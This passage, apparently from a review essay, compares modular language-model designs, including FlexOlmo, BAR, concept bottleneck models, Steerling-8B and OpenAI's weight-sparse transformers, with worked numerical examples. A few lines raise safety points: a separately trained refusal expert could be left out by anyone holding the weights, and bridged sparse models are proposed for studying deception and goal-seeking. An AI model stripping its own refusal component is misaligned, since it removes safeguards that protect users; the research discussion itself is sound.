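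The drawback is that nobody controls where the boundaries fall. A developer who wants to remove virology may find that EMO has grouped it with nutrition and first aid. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restricting access to biomedical ones, but their main experiments show only that a chosen subset of experts is enough for a subject. The other experts could still hold knowledge of that subject, a problem the CSS pieces in parameter decomposition also had. EMO's attention blocks and shared expert, which run on every subject, may hold some of the knowledge too.

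The groups may also change from one training run to the next. Rossigneux and Haroun compared separate runs with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of image classes that shared a module in the four-module run, 28% also shared one in the eight-module run. The expected share would be 14% by chance, and about 48% if each of the four modules had split neatly in half. The divisions weren't arbitrary, but a developer who worked out what each module did in one network would have to check again in the next. With EMO, the developer would have to identify whole groups of experts, whereas designs such as Monet aim to make each expert understandable on its own.

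The training signal determines what kind of component can form. Documents tend to stay on one topic, so document boundaries produce topic components. The noise experiment produced function components because its task consisted of four separate functions. Neither signal is likely to isolate a disposition such as flattery, which can appear in a document on any subject. Under EMO's rule, flattery in a medical text trains the medical experts and flattery in a film review trains the film experts, so every pool could end up with its own copy of the habit.

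## Training components apart and joining them

EMO and GRAM train all their components in a single run, so each component can learn to depend on unspecified details of the others. Training each component separately prevents this. The components can then work together only through something they already shared, such as a starting network or an agreed form of output.

### From shared attention to separate models

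The first designs sorted text by where it came from, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave each of eight such domains its own MLP in every layer of a transformer. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) trained a complete language model for each domain. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) also trained complete models, but then merged them into a single MoE.

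| | DEMix | Branch-Train-Merge | Branch-Train-MiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | attention and all other non-MLP weights | starting weights only | starting weights, then averaged attention |
| Separate | one MLP per domain in each layer | one whole model per domain | one whole model per domain, later only its MLPs |
| How outputs combine | weighted mixture of the experts | weighted average of predictions | a router picks two experts per token in each layer |
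| Joint training after joining | none | none | 80 billion tokens, using all the data |

A DEMix model can estimate the domain of an unlabelled text from how well each expert has predicted it so far:

P(domain | text) ∝ P(text | domain) × P(domain).

If the medical expert assigns the text four times the probability that the news expert does, and the two domains were equally likely beforehand, the medical expert gets a weight of 0.8 and the news expert gets 0.2. A developer can add a domain by training one new expert with everything else frozen, so the model can't lose what it learned about earlier domains.

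Removal is less clean. In the smallest model Gururangan and colleagues tested, switching off a domain's expert raised average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, while a model retrained without the domain scored 30.6. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The shared attention blocks had trained on every domain, so they probably kept some of what they learned from the removed one.

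In Branch-Train-Merge, Li and colleagues trained one *seed* model, copied it, and trained each copy on a single domain, with nothing shared between the copies after the seed phase. The copies contribute only their next-token probabilities, which the system averages with weights like those in DEMix. Any model with the same vocabulary could join, so this interface is fairly close to a published standard like the power supply's voltages. Deleting a model removes everything the system learned from that model's domain, as long as the seed model never trained on that domain.

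With models of 1.3 billion parameters and equal numbers of training updates, the separately trained models had a perplexity of 13.0 on the training domains, compared with 13.7 for DEMix and 14.2 for an ordinary transformer. The drawback is that several models must run at once. Li and colleagues could avoid this by averaging the models' weights into one network, which raised perplexity slightly, but this worked only because the models shared a seed. When the models started from the same random weights with no seed phase, the averaged network had a perplexity in the thousands.

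Averaging predictions also limits how well the models can combine what they have learned. Suppose a medical model has learned that a drug's dose is 3 mg per kilogram but can't multiply, and a mathematics model can multiply but hasn't learned the dose. If a user asks for the dose for a 70 kg patient, neither model gives 210 a high probability, so their average doesn't either. The pair can succeed only if the medical model first writes "3 × 70" in the text, so that the mathematics model gets it as input.

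Branch-Train-MiX combines the experts inside every layer instead. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, at Meta, trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the copies' MLPs as experts, added the original model's MLP as a fourth, averaged the other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data. The combined model averaged 47.9 across five kinds of test, against 43.4 for the same models joined by Branch-Train-Merge. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, which the Branch-Train-Merge version didn't have.

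In a shorter run, freezing the experts during the joint stage hardly changed the average score. The separately trained MLPs apparently needed little further training, and the joint stage mainly repaired the averaged attention and trained the router. However, an expert's training data didn't determine what the merged model used it for. The router relied heavily on the code expert for both mathematics and code when trained with load balancing, but barely used it at all without load balancing.

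### FlexOlmo

Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place for its final stage, which is impossible if a hospital or newspaper can't hand its data over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that stage. Their method has four steps:

1. A developer trains a public model on web text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to every layer, starting from the public model's own MLP, and freezes the public expert and the attention blocks.
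3. The owner trains the new expert on private data while the frozen public expert runs beside it.
4. The owner sends back the new expert, and the developer adds it to the public model.

No owner sees another's data or expert. The experts are compatible because each learned to work with the same frozen network, which Shi and colleagues call an anchor. Without this coordinated training, the combined model averaged 38.8 on their tests, barely above the public model's 36.9, while the full method reached 47.8.

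The router also has to come together from separate pieces, one row of its matrix per expert. An expert's score for a token is

score = *r* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the token's activations, *r* is the expert's row and *b* is a bias. To get a starting value for *r*, the owner runs sample documents through an existing model that turns each document into a list of numbers, then averages the lists. Training adjusts the row along with the expert. To assemble the router, the developer stacks the rows.

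The bias is needed because each expert has been trained only against the public expert, never against the other experts. Suppose that on some token the public expert scores 2.0, the mathematics expert 2.6 and the news expert 2.3. A bias of −0.5 lowers the last two scores to 2.1 and 1.8, so an expert stays ahead of the public one only if its original lead was more than 0.5.

An owner can withdraw by removing the expert and its row, without any retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. As with a LoRA adapter, nothing learned from the private data stays behind. But this guarantee covers only the owner's dataset, not its subject. If the public web text contains virology, the model will still contain some knowledge of virology after a virology laboratory withdraws.

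Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics set and checked whether it could continue them almost word for word. It succeeded for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on that set. They recommend additional privacy methods for owners with sensitive data.

To measure the cost of separate training, they compared a version with four experts (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) with an MoE trained on all the data together:

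| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo beats joint training on average when both use the same compute, and loses by 3.7 points when both see the same data. Performance drops most on code, where FlexOlmo scores 17.3. Its code expert scores 22.4 alone, so some of that skill was lost when the experts were joined. These FlexOlmo scores include light tuning of the router on public documents that resemble the private ones. Without that step, its average is 46.7.

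The final model had eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 on a larger set of tests, against 42.4 for the public model, an improvement of 24%. The paper's abstract gives 41%, which doesn't follow from these averages.

### Upgrading one expert at a time

Two projects from 2026 build on FlexOlmo. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of each expert was necessary. They subtracted the public expert's weights from each private expert's, broke the difference into rank-one pieces, and kept only the strongest. This reduced the model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised its score slightly, from 45.5 to 47.2. They chose how many pieces to keep using scores from the same tests, which biases the result upward. Still, most of what an expert contributes seems to be a fairly small correction to the public model, much like a LoRA adapter,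 and it is useless without that model.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether components can be replaced. They worked on post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into one that follows instructions. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and often *reinforcement learning*, where the model attempts tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. Their method, BAR, trains separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each beside a frozen copy of the original model's MLPs.

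They then swapped an older code expert for one with newer data and reinforcement learning, and kept the other experts as they were:

| | Code | Mathematics | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the old code expert | 33.4 | 56.6 | 45.9 | 94.3 | 36.8 |
| With the new code expert | 49.9 | 56.2 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

The code score improved by 16.5 points, and almost no other scores changed. Upgrading the mathematics expert worked just as well. This is close to the fourth property from the opening section, replacement without retraining the rest, with three qualifications.

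The router needs retraining after every change, although a small sample of data (5% of the fine-tuning set) is enough. FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything shared failed here, because the mathematics expert learned nothing from reinforcement learning until the researchers unfroze the shared attention layers. They therefore let each expert's training alter its own copy of the shared layers and averaged the copies afterwards, so adding an expert can slightly change the layers that all the others use. If the developer wants a better original model, every expert needs retraining.

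The model also depends on running its experts together. It scored 56.2 on mathematics with all five active on every token, 19.5 with three, and 12.2 with one. Either the router often fails to pick the mathematics expert, or that expert needs the others' outputs too. In both cases, the model's mathematical ability depends on more than the mathematics expert.

The safety expert is a disposition component because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding it raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed the score in every other category by less than two points. Morrison and colleagues think separation helps because, in ordinary post-training, later work on mathematics and code can weaken refusals the model learned earlier. Separation would presumably also make it easy for anyone with the weights to leave the expert out.

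BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. Its main attraction is that adding domains takes less training. A developer who adds four domains one at a time, retraining on all the domains so far each time, does 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of training. BAR needs four, plus the router.

A different design, Branch-Train-Stitch, keeps each expert model whole. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), it trains only small layers that convert activations between a central hub model and the experts. This is a form of model stitching in which those layers, rather than the experts, are adapted to make the models compatible.

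### Whole systems with readable interfaces

Except for those in Branch-Train-Merge, these experts all exchange activations. The alternative is to keep whole systems separate and join them through readable text, code or data, as chatbot products already do. K. Eric Drexler applied this idea to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. In this picture, AI systems also increasingly develop new services. Drexler argued that such a collection could be as capable as a superintelligent agent without containing any single system that pursues long-term goals of its own.

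One general system may work better than a set of specialist services. A specialist service receives only the information its designers thought to pass to it, and training on many tasks at once has turned out to help with each of them. The same language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. A company that assembles narrow services has to compete with one that trains a single model and lets it act. Part of Drexler's case still holds, because people can use a general model for bounded tasks, but the limits then come from how they use it rather than how it is built.

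Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, propose building many specialised systems of the kind Drexler described, written as far as possible in ordinary code. A language model would write the program in small changes, each checked by people and automatic tests before being accepted. Their best precedent is the chess engine Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, it gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines.

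They also built a small prototype that recognises one class of flower, mostly daisies. One tiny network detects petals and another detects the central disk, each with about 90% accuracy. A third combines their outputs to find flower heads, and further networks handle leaves and stems. The researchers then replaced the petal network with one trained from a different random start on slightly different data. Accuracy didn't drop noticeably, even though they hadn't retrained the part that used the petal network's output.

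Unlike FlexOlmo's, this swap needed no common starting network, because the labels had already fixed what the petal network's output meant. But the complete system was right only 76% of the time on a test where guessing gives 50%. A single ordinary network of about the same size as one component reached 92%. Segerie and Gédéon also had to sort the training images by hand, because the AI tools they tried were too unreliable.

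The proposal's central problem, which its proponents acknowledge, is that nobody knows whether a system divided into readable parts can match AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, or even GPT-2. If much of what a network knows has no short description, a plainly coded version will be either much weaker or too long for anyone to check. The proposal also depends on an AI that is very good at programming, which at present only deep learning can produce, so developers would have to confine that AI while it wrote the safer system.

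### Self-driving cars and the width of an interface

Makers of self-driving cars have faced the same choice. In the traditional design, a perception component turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction component forecasts where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. Engineers can score perception against labelled recordings and test the planner separately on simulated object lists. After a near miss with a cyclist, they can find out whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or detected them but planned badly.

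An end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor signals into a driving path. Engineers can test the path, but only with real or realistically simulated sensor data, and it is much harder to trace a mistake to one part of the network. However, training can preserve any detail that improves the driving, including details no engineer would have put in the object list.

Losing such a detail can substantially worsen a system's decisions even when every component works perfectly. Suppose the perception component outputs only "pedestrian standing at the kerb". Half of these pedestrians face the road, and 20% of those step out. The other half face away and never step out. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1 unit, and an emergency stop carries a penalty of 8.

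- A planner that sees only the report knows that 10% of pedestrians step out. Driving on costs 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on average, less than slowing down, so it always drives on.
- A planner that also knows which way the pedestrian is facing slows down for the first group, at a cost of 1, and drives on past the second, at a cost of 0. Its average cost is 0.5.

The missing detail worsens the result by 0.3 per pedestrian. Neither component's own test would reveal the problem, because perception reported exactly what the format required and the planner made the best choice available. Engineers can add a field for the direction a pedestrian is facing, but first they have to realise that the direction matters, and then every planner has to handle the new field.

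In 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended end-to-end training, partly by arguing that the boundary between perception, prediction and planning is hard to define. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a compromise that year. Its components pass learned activations to each other and train together, but the system also outputs objects and road features in a readable form that engineers can use for checking and simulation.

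Language models show a similar pattern. Sukhbaatar et al. and Shi et al. both got higher average scores by joining experts inside the layers than by averaging their final predictions. A model's internal state can also carry far more information than a token of text. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while FlexOlmo's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 16. Much of that capacity may go unused, but nobody has to decide in advance which parts will matter.

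A wide interface is also much harder to standardise. Averaging predictions works with any model that has the right vocabulary, whereas a FlexOlmo expert works with only one public model. Waymo's compromise only partly avoids this tradeoff. If a planner receives both the object list and the activations, a correct list no longer proves that the planner relied on it, and a replacement perception component would have to reproduce both.

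## Giving each component a defined, readable job

A developer who trains a GRAM module on virology papers, or a FlexOlmo expert on mathematics, knows which data shaped it but not what it computes. The same mathematics data could produce an expert that does arithmetic, recognises familiar types of problem, or mostly supplies the usual layout of worked answers. Some researchers therefore try to define each component's job during training. They specify the operation each part should perform, make the network predict named concepts before its final answer, or remove so many connections that people can understand those that remain.

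### Parts named after operations

The question "Where is the dog?" shares "dog" with "What color is the dog?" and "where" with "Where is the cat?" *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that uses this overlap to answer questions about images. For each question, the system assembles a new network from small reusable ones, called modules, following the question's grammar.

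In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), for example, "What color is the bird?" becomes `describe[color](find[bird])`. The "find" module takes the image and the word "bird" and spreads probability over the pixels, ideally putting most of it on the bird. The "describe" module averages the image's features, weighted by those probabilities, and turns the result into an answer. A module called "measure" originally did the counting. According to the *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017), it used only the output of "find".

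The modules train together on images, questions and correct answers. Nobody shows "find" where the birds are, so its name only records what the designers hope it will learn. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), the researchers accordingly named modules for their "potential functionality". Two of these modules, "exist" and "count", have exactly the same form:

*y* = *W*ᵀ*a*,

where *a* is the list of values that "find" produces and *W* holds learned weights. Each module has its own *W*, but only training can turn one of them into a counter.

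Correct answers may not be enough to do that. Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the question is how many dogs are black. The program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])), and a network could run it in two ways:

- "Find" selects all three dogs, "filter" keeps the two black ones, and "count" gives 2.
- "Find" selects only the black dogs, "filter" keeps everything it receives, and "count" gives 2.

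Both networks give the right answer, so training does not favor the intended division of work. The difference matters when an engineer replaces a module. If the second network got a perfect new "find" module, "find" would select all three dogs, "filter" would keep them all, and the answer would change to 3, which is wrong.

### Checking the names

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module performs the operation it is named for, a property called *faithfulness*. In one task, NLVR2, the model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An object detector proposes boxes around possible objects, and each module then gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The researchers supplied the correct program for every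 sentence, so any mistakes came from the modules.

The modules were scored by F1, which is high only if a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The detector misses some objects, so the highest possible score was 0.89.

The design of the "count" module mattered a great deal. The most flexible version, Layer-count, uses both the image's features and the probabilities from the earlier modules. Sum-count only adds up the probabilities and has no weights to train. This is rather crude, because 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. Like Sum-count, Graph-count doesn't use the image's features, but it has a few hundred trainable weights and learns to discount overlapping boxes and low probabilities.

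| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, modules pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Layer-count was the most accurate version and by far the least faithful. In one example, its "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet "count" output the correct answer, three. This "count" module received enough information about the image to do the work of "find" itself. The other two versions of "count" depend on the probabilities they receive, so training has to improve "find" to get the count right.

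The last three rows of the table show the effects of two further changes, hiding words from modules and pretraining. A language model's representation of "car" in the phrase "red car" may already contain "red", which would let "find" look for red cars directly and leave "filter" with nothing to do. Hiding the words that a module isn't supposed to use prevents this. For pretraining, the researchers taught "find" and "filter" on a different dataset where the correct boxes were known, then trained the whole system on NLVR2 without such labels. Together, the two changes raised faithfulness to more than four times that of Layer-count and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. An ordinary network without modules scored 71.7%.

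Even the best version reached only about half the maximum faithfulness score. Its "find" module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.22 on rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 on safety pins. Passing a test on dogs is therefore weak evidence of how the same module will handle a rare object.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested modules that answer questions about written passages, such as reports of American football games, using an error score where lower is better. Training some modules on the intermediate results they should produce cut the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, the error was 8.4, because the "find" module then had to pick out the longest touchdown instead of listing all of them. In versions trained without example programs, adding a general-purpose module that could answer directly raised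 the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but also raised the error from 6.9 to 9.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new combinations. On images, the least faithful model tended to do best on unfamiliar kinds of program. On text, the researchers trained models on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums, and the extra supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. The supervision may have raised the score directly rather than by making the modules more faithful, so this gain isn't clear evidence that faithfulness helps.

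A fully faithful "find" module would be close to the power supply in the opening section, because its location is known and its job is easy to state. People can draw the right answers for a separate test, and the output is always one probability per box, whichever training run produced the module. The main difficulty is that somebody has to list the operations in advance. People can do this for counting dogs, but nobody has a list of the operations needed to continue any piece of text.

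### Naming the signal between two parts

A *concept bottleneck model* requires less foresight. Its developers don't specify any operations, only the meaning of the signals that pass between two parts of the network. The first part, *g*, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part, *f*, computes the answer from that list alone:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*).

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer, and *c* is a list of concept scores between 0 and 1. The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answers. Developers can train the two parts separately, or together on the loss

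*L* = *L*_answer + λ(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ),

where *L*₁ to *L*ₖ are the losses on the *k* concepts and λ sets how much they count.

Suppose a model uses two concepts, "webbed feet" and "hooked beak", to decide whether a photograph shows a duck or a hawk. It computes

P(duck) = σ(6 × webbed − 4 × hooked − 1),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. In one photograph, reeds hide the duck's feet, and the model scores "webbed feet" at 0.1 and "hooked beak" at 0.2. The sum is 0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.2, which gives a duck a probability of only 0.23. A birdwatcher who saw the feet can change the first score to 1. The sum becomes 4.2 and the probability rises to 0.99. The birdwatcher has corrected one mistake without retraining anything or knowing how the model processes images.

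This correction works only if the score means "webbed feet" and nothing else. Suppose the model must now tell ducks from geese, and its only two concepts are still "webbed feet" and "hooked beak". Both birds have webbed feet and neither has a hooked beak, so the concepts don't distinguish them. But the model could score webbed feet at 0.98 for ducks and 0.90 for geese. Both scores correctly indicate webbed feet, but *f* can separate the birds by checking whether the score is above 0.94. This is called *leakage*, which means that concept scores carry information beyond what their labels describe.

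Joint training rewards leakage unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is large. Giving geese a webbed-foot score of 0.90 instead of 0.98 raises the concept loss on each goose from about 0.02 to 0.11. Guessing between ducks and geese has an answer loss of about 0.69, and the signal hidden in the score removes nearly all of it. If a birdwatcher then corrects a goose's score from 0.90 to 1, the model's answer will change from goose to duck. Installing a more accurate concept detector that gave every webbed foot a score of 0.99 would also make the model label geese as ducks.

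Training *g* on the concept labels alone removes the incentive to encode extra information in the scores, but some can still get in. If geese often stand in long grass, their feet will be harder to see and their scores will tend to be lower. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove this information, but the model would then have to guess between ducks and geese. The developer could add "long neck" to the list of concepts if they thought of it and could label it, but nobody can expect to have a complete list for text on every subject.

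### Language models with named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied this approach to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model in February, after training on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its internal representation has three parts: about 33,000 named concepts that the developers supplied with labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder for everything else. A linear step turns them into a score for each possible token, so the score is a plain sum:

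token score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

If a named concept such as "genetics" adds 3 to a word's score, a discovered concept adds 2, and the remainder adds 1, the total is 6. Switching off "genetics" lowers it to 3. A reader can see exactly how much of the prediction came from the named concept, but the discovered concept might also be related to genetics.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to token scores, and that deleting the remainder has only a small effect on several standard tests. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on the remainder. However, the 84% includes discovered concepts, which outnumber the named ones by about three to one and have no name until somebody works out what they mean. The remainder bypasses the concepts altogether. Guide Labs' claim in *Scaling Interpretable Language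 Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" is therefore too strong.

The company also reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which means that a text containing a concept scores higher for that concept than a text without it about 96% of the time. A high AUC doesn't rule out leakage. In the bird example, "webbed feet" would have a perfect AUC if ducks scored 0.98, geese scored 0.90 and every hawk scored below 0.90.

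A sceptical forum post, also headed *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without giving those concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The sum partly addresses this, because changing a concept's score changes the output. It is still uncertain whether the score measures the concept its label names. The sum also covers only the last step, so it can show that "genetics" raised the probability of a word, but not how the earlier layers produced the "genetics" score.

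Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how a developer can respond to harmful output by identifying the concepts that contributed most to it and suppressing them while the model is running. In one of the company's examples, this steered the model away from giving instructions for explosive devices. Examples chosen by the company can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often it fails or what else it changes. Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it, so outsiders can test the finished model but can't easily train a second one without concept labels to see what difference the labels make.

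In the company's own tests, Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2-7B on average and uses less training compute. This suggests that named concepts don't have to ruin a model's performance, although LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023. Someone can turn a concept up or down in place, but replacing the concept layer with one from another model would require both layers to use the same list of concepts and give the scores the same meanings, including for the 100,000 concepts that nobody named in advance.

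### Making the parts simple enough to read

Developers can also focus on making each part simple and name the parts after training. One approach is to use many small experts, as in Monet (Park, Ahn, Kim and Kang, 2025), whose name stands for "mixture of monosemantic experts", or experts that each have a single meaning. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cites Monet alongside *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, which presents a design with a similar aim.

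Smaller experts allow more precise removal than in Command A+, where researchers removed experts in groups of 16. But a small component can still have several jobs, as polysemantic neurons show. Researchers would need removal and retraining tests like those on GRAM's modules to establish that an expert has only one job. An expert that passed these tests might still work only in the network it was trained with, like a GRAM module.

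Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried simplifying the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from every number in the residual stream, so one concept can easily spread over many places (superposition). If a neuron can read from only a handful of those numbers, its connections have to be much more selective.

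After every update, the training program keeps a fixed number of the largest weights in each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. If a row contains 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.9 and the program keeps two, the row becomes 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.9. The program still computes updates for the zeros, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight larger than one of those kept. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the program gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also limits activations, but less severely, keeping about one in four.

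### Isolating a circuit

The researchers trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible completions each. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest *circuit* that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons and attention channels, and the edges between them, which are the nonzero weights. The search gives each node an on/off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. A node that is off is held at its average value over the training data rather than set to zero. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right completion.

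The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights in use) that predicted code equally well. The circuits could do the tasks with every other node held at its average value. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply. Together, these results are good evidence that the researchers had found the parts that matter, at least for these tasks.

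The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output forward. The model then writes a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

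Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. It marks every open bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. An engineer can see from this that the model should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100, which is below the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long lists, and it did fail. They could also make it fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, so studying the circuit had exposed a weakness that isn't limited to sparse models.

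These are some of the clearest mechanisms anyone has found in a language model, but the researchers chose them partly because they looked simple. They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Circuit size is also only a rough guide to whether people can understand the circuit.

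*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows this up by examining single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. The zeros need no explanation, so people can account for a large share of all the weights in a sparse model. But a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

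### The price, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency, so leading models are unlikely to be built this way. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020, to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger dense models.

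They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, connecting the two with a *bridge* before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards mixed models, whose computation starts in one network and crosses a bridge into the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

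A person can then find a readable signal in the sparse model, change it, and send the change across the bridge to the dense model. In a test with two four-layer models, the researchers gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote signal to "single" and converted the change for the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit aimed to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", which a colon should follow. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

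The mixed models allow a kind of replacement, because the sparse model's upper layers can take over from the dense model's. But the sparse layers and the bridges were trained for that one dense model, so the result is closer to a custom-made adapter than a standard part. Training also covered only mixtures that switch networks once. A four-layer transformer has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures of dense and sparse blocks, most of which switch more than once.

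The researchers propose training bridged models on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would take less effort than explaining a whole model, and would apply the method to dispositions. So far, they have demonstrated the method only on punctuation, where the right answer is obvious and a short text is enough to test it.

### Replacing a part that people can read

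A readable part is easier to replace. Another training run might produce a quote signal that is positive for single marks and negative for double ones. Connecting it to the original network would reverse every answer, but an engineer who can see this only needs to multiply the signal by −1. Nobody would know what to correct when swapping two FlexOlmo experts from different public models.

But the engineer also has to know everything else that uses the part. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and only 9 of those belong to the circuit. A new component that only matched quotation marks could disrupt whatever relies on the other 32. The problem is much worse for the bracket circuit, whose simplified diagram has four edges, while the parts involved, including some the diagram leaves out, have about 1,500.

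## Testing and replacing one component at a time

An engineer who replaces the quotation-mark detector in a sparse network can check that the new one recognises quotation marks, but the change could still disrupt other parts of the network that relied on the old one. Testing a component can therefore mean measuring what it does alone, what the system loses without it, or how its effect changes when other components are present. These measurements often give different results.

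### Why the measurements disagree

Suppose a system has two optional components, A and B, and gets these scores on a test:

| Components switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 58 |
| A only | 60 |
| B only | 55 |
| Neither | 50 |

By itself, B raises the score from 50 to 55, so it looks useful. But removing B from the complete system raises the score from 58 to 60, so it also looks slightly harmful. Both results are correct, and they differ because of the interaction between A and B:

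interaction = *f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(none),

where *f* is the score with only the named components on. Here the interaction is 58 − 60 − 55 + 50 = −7. A adds 10 points alone and B adds 5, so the pair would score 65 if their effects simply added up. It scores 7 points less.

A negative interaction can mean that two components interfere with each other, as the LoRA adapters for different subjects did when researchers switched them all on. It can also mean that they do the same job. If either A or B is enough to answer a question, the score is 1 with one or both of them on and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Removing only one of them leaves the score at 1, so an engineer who relied on single ablations would conclude that the system needs neither. The components in the table must interfere to some extent, because adding B to A lowers the score.

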